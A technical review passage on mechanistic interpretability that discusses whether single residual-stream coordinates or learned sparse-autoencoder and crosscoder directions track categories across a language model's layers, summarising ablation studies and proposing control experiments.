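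The change may instead have lasted until the output, but in coordinates that have little weight in the scores of the category's words. This is possible because the coordinates that mark a category at one layer mostly aren't the ones that mark it at another. Recording the flipped coordinates at later layers would help to decide between the two explanations. If the model rebuilds the pattern, they should return to their old signs. Two of the other models responded to flips with eight layers still to go, so a flip doesn't have to come right at the end to have an effect.

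A much earlier change can have a large effect if it covers every coordinate. Nalagatla and colleagues corrupted the subject of a prompt and then, at a single layer, restored each coordinate's sign from the normal run but kept the corrupted magnitudes. In the first 15% of the layers, this recovered a median of 94 to 100% of the answer's lost probability in eight models. Random signs reduced the probability further. If the values are Gaussian and the two sets of magnitudes are unrelated, the repaired vector has a cosine of 2/π, or 0.64, with the normal one. This cosine is the same in any set of axes, so the result shows that early hidden states matter but not that single coordinates do.

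Setting a coalition to its expected signs didn't make the models produce the category. To get that result, Nalagatla and colleagues instead changed the inputs to attention's output matrix, up to 150 to 300 of them at each of many middle layers. A language model classified 60 to 77% of the resulting texts as both on topic and fluent. These inputs aren't coordinates of the residual stream, so the method can't confirm an interpretable stream there.

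### Overwriting the sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues could steer the sentiment of their recurrent network's output by changing one unit. They fixed this sentiment unit at 1 or −1 for every step while the network generated product reviews. At 1, the reviews praised hammocks and trousers, and at −1, they complained about broken or badly fitting products. Some negative reviews also contained praise, which Radford and colleagues suggest reflects the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They present random samples as evidence and do not test the effect of fixing a different unit.

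A single unit could have an effect more easily in this experiment because the network has only one layer, so no later layer could rebuild the unit's old value, and because the unit was fixed at every step, so the network could not restore that value at later steps. An experiment that changes a transformer's coordinate once, at one layer, has neither advantage.

Other units held much of the same information as the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed that unit from a classifier's input features and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of shorter reviews it rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment unit on the shorter reviews.

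This doesn't contradict the result of Radford and colleagues. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input, not from the running network, so the other units could still have received information from it. Their experiment shows that a classifier can detect sentiment without the unit, while overwriting the unit shows that the text the network generates depends on it.

Small groups of units can matter in transformers too, at least inside the MLP. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), zeroing the two to four highest-ranked MLP neurons in every layer sharply reduced how far the hidden states pointed along an emotion direction, and zeroing more, up to 128 per layer, made little further difference. But each MLP neuron has a separate role in the computation, unlike a residual stream coordinate. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single important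 axis for sentiment in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, but that axis is a direction and not one of the model's own coordinates.

The combined effect of several changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. In an example from *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), changing neuron 700 in one layer of a RoBERTa model altered the sentiment the model assigned to a sentence, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. An experiment that changes units only in large groups could therefore miss one that matters.

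### Removing outlier coordinates

Outlier coordinates are the clearest case in which a few residual stream coordinates matter a great deal. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a handful of them in six models of the BERT family, and performance dropped significantly. This changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters, or fewer than 110 numbers in a model with 110 million parameters. Disabling such coordinates also affected four other models, including GPT-2, to varying degrees. *BERT Busters* attributes the damage to large normalisation gains and offsets that occur together in the same coordinate throughout the model, not to the size of the values alone.

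Normalisation can spread the damage to every text. Setting an outlier to zero lowers the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, so every other coordinate reaches the next layer larger than usual. In the earlier example of one value of 100 among 4,096 coordinates, the others would almost double. For a massive activation of 1,000, they would become about 16 times as large.

A model can depend on a coordinate that carries no information about the text. If a massive activation were 1,000 in every text, setting it to its average would change nothing, but setting it to zero could ruin the output. A large drop in general performance after zeroing a coordinate is therefore no evidence that the coordinate is a stream for code, since the drop would have to be larger for code than for other text.

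### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond strongly to one class of image matter more than other units. For each unit, they compared the average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with the average over all other classes, μ_other:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other).

A unit's class selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to all classes and 1 if it is active for only one. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

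Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. The results were similar when they measured mutual information instead of selectivity. They warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

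However, an average over all classes can hide a large effect on one. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognised 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by 0.06 points. Across units, a unit's selectivity did predict the largest loss that removing it caused in any single class.

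Zhou and colleagues then repeated the experiment along random directions. They rotated a layer's units, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing original units caused larger losses in particular classes than removing rotated ones. The largest of 365 class losses will always look high partly by chance, but this affects both sets of axes equally, so the comparison is fair. The network's own axes therefore mattered for particular classes, though the same may not hold for residual stream coordinates.

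Redundancy remains a problem for all such experiments. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing one unit can have little effect because other units hold the same information, and that this may explain why studies of selective units disagree.

### An experiment that would confirm a stream

The rotation experiment of Zhou and colleagues could be adapted to a language model. After finding a candidate coordinate for code on one set of texts, researchers would take new code texts and replace the coordinate's value at an early layer with its value from a recipe of similar length and ending. The remaining layers would run normally. If the coordinate is a stream that the model uses, code-like continuations should become less likely relative to others. Equally large changes to the coordinate in news or recipes should have little effect on predictions unrelated to code.

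The change should also have a larger effect than equally large changes in random directions. For small changes, we can calculate what to expect. Let g be the gradient of the outcome, which gives the rate at which the outcome changes with each coordinate. A change of size δ in coordinate i changes the outcome by about δgᵢ, while a change of the same size in a random direction typically changes it by δ|g|/√d. The coordinate's advantage is therefore

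√d × |gᵢ| / |g|.

If the axes are arbitrary, the advantage is around 1 for a typical coordinate and about 3.8 for the largest of 4,096. A coordinate that accounted for a tenth of the squared length of the gradient g would have an advantage of about 20. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all coordinates, so screening them this way before making larger changes takes little compute.

A stricter comparison, as in the rotation control for separation, takes the best axis from each of many random rotations and changes the hidden state by the same amount along that axis. If changing the original coordinate has no larger effect than these changes, the model may use the coordinate, but no more than it uses many other directions.

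If changing the coordinate has no effect, the model may be rebuilding it in later layers or using copies elsewhere. One could test for rebuilding by also holding the coordinate at the recipe's value in all later layers. To test for copies, one could change the best 2, 4, 8 and more coordinates together and compare the effects with those of changing equal numbers of the best rotated axes. If the stream is truly a single coordinate, changing only the best coordinate should produce most of the effect.

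## Learned directions followed across layers

A category without its own coordinate could still have a direction that persists across layers. Researchers mostly take such directions from sparse autoencoders and then have to match them between layers, because each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 1305 in one layer's autoencoder, for example, is unrelated to feature 1305 in the next.

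### What counts as the same feature

An autoencoder's encoder gives each feature an activation, which is zero for most features, and its decoder holds one direction for each feature. Researchers can therefore compare features between layers by their decoder directions and by the texts that activate them.

One way to match features across layers is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which requires no text. Another is to run the same texts through the model and pair features whose activations rise and fall together. These methods can disagree, because a feature may respond to the same texts at two layers but point in different directions. A third approach avoids matching by training one dictionary of features on several layers at once.

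### Matching by cosine

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces features backwards through Gemma 2 2B, Google's 26-layer model.

1. Choose a feature from the autoencoder for one layer's hidden states, and scale its decoder direction to length 1.
2. Compute its cosine with every decoder direction in three other autoencoders, trained on the previous layer's hidden states, this layer's attention output and this layer's MLP output. Keep the highest cosine from each.
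3. If only the previous hidden state gives a high cosine, the layer probably passed the feature on. If attention or the MLP gives one too, the layer probably processed the feature. If only attention or the MLP does, the feature is probably new.
4. Move to the best match in the previous layer and repeat.

Suppose a model has three coordinates and the chosen direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The previous layer's dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose cosines with the chosen direction are 0.96 and 0.36. The best match from the MLP is (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.48, and the best from attention is (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The layer seems to have passed on the previous layer's feature, rotated by about 16 degrees.

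Real hidden states have many more coordinates, so chance matches are weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, each hidden state has 2,304 coordinates, and the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given direction. But a chain of good matches can still end far from where it began. If each of 25 steps had a cosine of 0.96 and turned the feature in a new random direction, the first and last directions would have a cosine of about 0.36.

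Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches were causal by subtracting a matched predecessor from the hidden state and checking whether the later feature switched off. It switched off much more often when they subtracted the best match than when they subtracted one chosen at random from the five best, so the ranking by cosine gives some information about how the model computes the feature.

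### How long features last

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched features across the layers of GPT-2 small by how strongly their activations correlated over 10 million tokens. One of the resulting chains of matched features responded to panic.

| Layer | Correlation with the matched feature in the next layer | Automatic description |
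| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.97 | panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | the word "panic" |
| 3 | 0.99 | fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | the concept of panic |

A language model writes the feature descriptions, and they vary more than the activations do, so a changed description is weak evidence that a feature has changed.

Most features didn't last like this. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. They found no sign that the features that disappeared were still in the next layer's hidden states but absent from its autoencoder.

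Features in Gemma 2 seem to last longer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired all the features of two layers one to one, choosing the pairing that made the decoder directions as similar as possible overall. A language model then judged whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. The similarity in meaning declined gradually from starting layers 10, 12 and 20, but remained substantial for about five layers. By comparison, if half the features disappeared at every layer, about 3% would remain after five layers.

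The two studies used different models, and requiring a correlation of 0.95 is a much stricter test than requiring a similar description. Their results also differ by depth. In GPT-2 small, turnover was highest in the later layers, whereas Balagansky and colleagues found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the early layers and many more after layer 10. Laptev and colleagues likewise found that features had erratic origins up to about layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 16, a growing share of features came only from the previous hidden state, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone.

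Some of the trouble in the early layers may come from the autoencoders. In layers 0 to 4, the average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 from one autoencoder to the next, but in layers 5 to 24 it stays between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to autoencoders with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next hidden state better.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that identically trained autoencoders learn different features. A feature may therefore seem to vanish between layers 8 and 9 only because the second training run divided up the hidden states differently. Matching two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starts would provide a useful baseline. If 40% of their features had no partner at 0.95, a turnover of 50% between layers would be weak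 evidence that the features themselves had changed.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder directions can both select the same partner even when neither closely resembles it, because the best available match may still be poor. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) adds a test of whether removing either feature in a pair has the same effect on the output. In an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

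Features are even harder to match between distant layers. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports that, in tests on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, competing methods were less accurate when the layers were far apart.

### One dictionary, one direction

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on hidden states from every layer, treating each layer's hidden state as a separate example. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, as a coordinate does, so its activation can be plotted across layers.

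For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, averaging over both tokens makes it seem to span several layers.

To measure how widely a feature's activity spreads across layers, Lawson and colleagues treated its activations as weights on the layers and calculated the variance of the layer number. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for a typical feature was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together, so features were active at widely separated layers. For a single token, the variance was only 1 to 10% of that feature's variance over all tokens. Using the tuned lens, which translates each layer's hidden states into axes closer to those of the final layer, gave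 broadly similar results.

This is discouraging for the search for a fixed direction that stays active, but the autoencoder may exaggerate how briefly features last. It keeps only the 32 strongest features for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero. It also rescales the hidden states, so a contribution of constant size shrinks in relative terms as the hidden state grows. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, the contribution loses about 40% of its relative size over 12 layers. A feature can therefore drop out of the top 32 even though nothing has removed it from the residual stream. Plotting the hidden state's value along the feature's direction, without the cutoff, would show whether that had happened.

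### Crosscoders and turning directions

A crosscoder lets a feature's direction change. It reads the hidden states of all layers together and gives feature i one activation,

fᵢ = max(0, Σₗ eᵢ(l)·h(l) + bᵢ),

where eᵢ(l) holds the encoder weights for layer l and bᵢ is a constant. It then approximates each layer's hidden state by adding up fᵢdᵢ(l) over all features, plus a constant vector for that layer. The decoder direction dᵢ(l) can differ between layers, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present at each one. Training penalises the activation multiplied by the sum of these lengths, which discourages a feature from appearing in layers where it isn't needed.

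Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and presented the results as preliminary. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on both sides, often so gradually that their vectors had substantial length across most or all layers. The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

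Decoder length may overstate how widely a feature is spread across layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) defines a score that is 1 if all of a feature's decoder length is in one layer and equals the number of layers if the length is spread evenly. Crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M scored above 7. A similar score based on how much the feature affects each layer was much lower.

A learned direction can turn across layers, even though layers only add to the residual stream, because a later layer can add a new vector whenever the feature is active. If the feature contributes a vector of length 1, and the next layer adds a vector of length 0.3 at right angles to it, their sum points 17 degrees away from the original. The original contribution is still there, so the projection onto the old direction is unchanged. A fixed direction, or a coordinate, can therefore keep separating a category after the learned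 direction has turned away from it, as long as later layers don't cancel the old contribution or add too much unrelated variation along it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that, in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the hidden state it receives. Such a function responds to a given feature the same way each time, so it would turn the feature's direction consistently. In the same model, a vector added before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third keeps up to eight tenths.

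Oskin also compared what components in the middle of the model write with what later components read. When Oskin described the written vectors by their effect on the output tokens and the reading weights in terms of their own layer, the correlation was −0.02. Describing both in terms of the reading layer raised it to 0.28. A direction learned at one layer may therefore poorly predict what another layer reads.

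### What the lasting directions track

Most autoencoder features are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than 10%. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense features in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the features' directions from the hidden states and trained a new autoencoder, it learned hardly any dense features, so these features aren't just an accident of training.

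Many dense features come in pairs with almost opposite directions. An autoencoder feature can't have a negative activation, so it takes two features to represent an axis with meaningful values on both sides of zero, while a coordinate represents it with a single signed number.

Several of the dense features track position. Some follow the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10, and others follow the distance from the start of the text throughout the model. These position features, like GPT-2's position coordinates, could be mistaken for category streams. Other dense features, in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, many with an AUC of about 0.8.

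A direction can also last without keeping its meaning. One pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the hidden state towards one side often shifted the model's continuation towards the matching topic in that text. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pairs may keep track of whatever topic is current. (They could explain fewer than half of the dense features.)

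As a group, the most active features span similar directions within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and the directions change sharply in the last few layers. This doesn't show that each feature persists throughout either range, because features can exchange directions while the group still spans the same ones.

It usually takes several features to cover a category of words. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used published autoencoders for Llama 3 8B. For each of 17 parts of speech, they ranked features by their weight in a probe and kept the fewest needed so that 95% of the words activated at least one of them.

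| Features needed | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 categories, without duplicates | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Adpositions, such as "of" and "in" | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

The total hardly changes, although the numbers for individual categories change severalfold. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the categories rely on different features at different depths. That seems likely, but because each layer has its own autoencoder, we would have to match features across layers, rather than just count them, to tell whether a noun feature at layer 30 continues one from layer 2.

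The groups generalise to new text, but they also respond to many words outside their category. On new, simple sentences such as "I see the dog", they detected 94% of the words they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some of the false detections came from features that respond to the first token of any text. The selection rule also contributes, because it rewards coverage and doesn't penalise false alarms. If a group has 34 features and each is independently active on 3% of other words, at least one will be active on about 64% of those words. On new text from the original corpus, the groups still covered about 95% or more of the words in most categories, but they overlapped there too.

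In a more exploratory forum post, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) looked for directions that only certain texts use. The analysis restricted the updates in Llama 3 8B to the strongest directions for one text, then added more until the text was as probable as in the unrestricted model. For one text, this took 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. The sets of directions for four texts overlapped as much as random sets would, to within about 1%. About half of 1,291 generated texts used even the least-used dimension, which tailcalled took as evidence that the model reserves no dimensions for a single domain.

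The post describes this as something like a null result after a few days' work, and says that pooling all layers may have obscured structure within individual layers. The test was also too coarse to find a code direction. Two random sets of 1,886 dimensions share about 868, and 1% of that is nearly nine, so the test could easily miss a few directions specific to code. Most of the generated texts were mathematics exercises, which made differences between domains even harder to find.

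### Choosing between a coordinate and a learned direction

Each method gives up something that a person following a category might want.

| What is followed | Same direction at every layer | Separate value at every layer | Training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate | yes | yes | none |
| Matched autoencoder features | no | yes | one autoencoder per layer |
| Multi-layer autoencoder feature | yes | yes, but often zero | about the same as one autoencoder per layer |
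| Crosscoder feature | no | no | about the same as one equally large autoencoder per layer |

A crosscoder lets a feature's direction vary the most between layers, but it can't show how the feature's strength changes across layers for one text, because it gives each feature a single activation for all layers. The lengths of its decoder vectors show in which layers a feature is generally strong. At large compute budgets, it needs about twice as much computation as separate autoencoders to reach the same training objective, according to Lindsey and colleagues, but it describes the whole model with far fewer features.

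Lawson and colleagues trained most of their multi-layer autoencoders in 12 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, but the largest took up to three days on a data-centre chip. For some models, researchers can skip this training by using published autoencoders. Bondielli and colleagues applied theirs in about ten minutes of chip time per layer.

A learned direction can combine coordinates to cancel shared noise, which no single coordinate can do. But an autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden states, and it may divide a category among dozens of features or lose part of it. In the parts-of-speech study, a probe on autoencoder features was 88% accurate at layer 30, compared with 92% for a probe on the raw hidden state. Bondielli and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes on autoencoder features didn't consistently beat simple baselines across 113 classification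 tasks. Heap and colleagues found that features can look interpretable even when the model has random weights.

For a category chosen in advance, such as code, we can learn a direction with less work than any of these requires. At each layer, we subtract the average hidden state of other texts from the average for code, using half of the labelled texts, and then measure how well the resulting direction separates code from other texts in the other half. This uses the same recordings as a plot of coordinates. The direction's score doesn't depend on the model's axes, so the only controls it needs are shuffled labels and matched texts, with no rotation control.

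Testing the direction learned at layer 10 on every other layer would show whether one fixed direction is enough. If it separates code from other text at layer 25 as well as layer 25's own direction does, the category has a stable direction. If it does much worse, the useful direction has changed, and a coordinate that works at layer 10 may not be the best one at layer 25.
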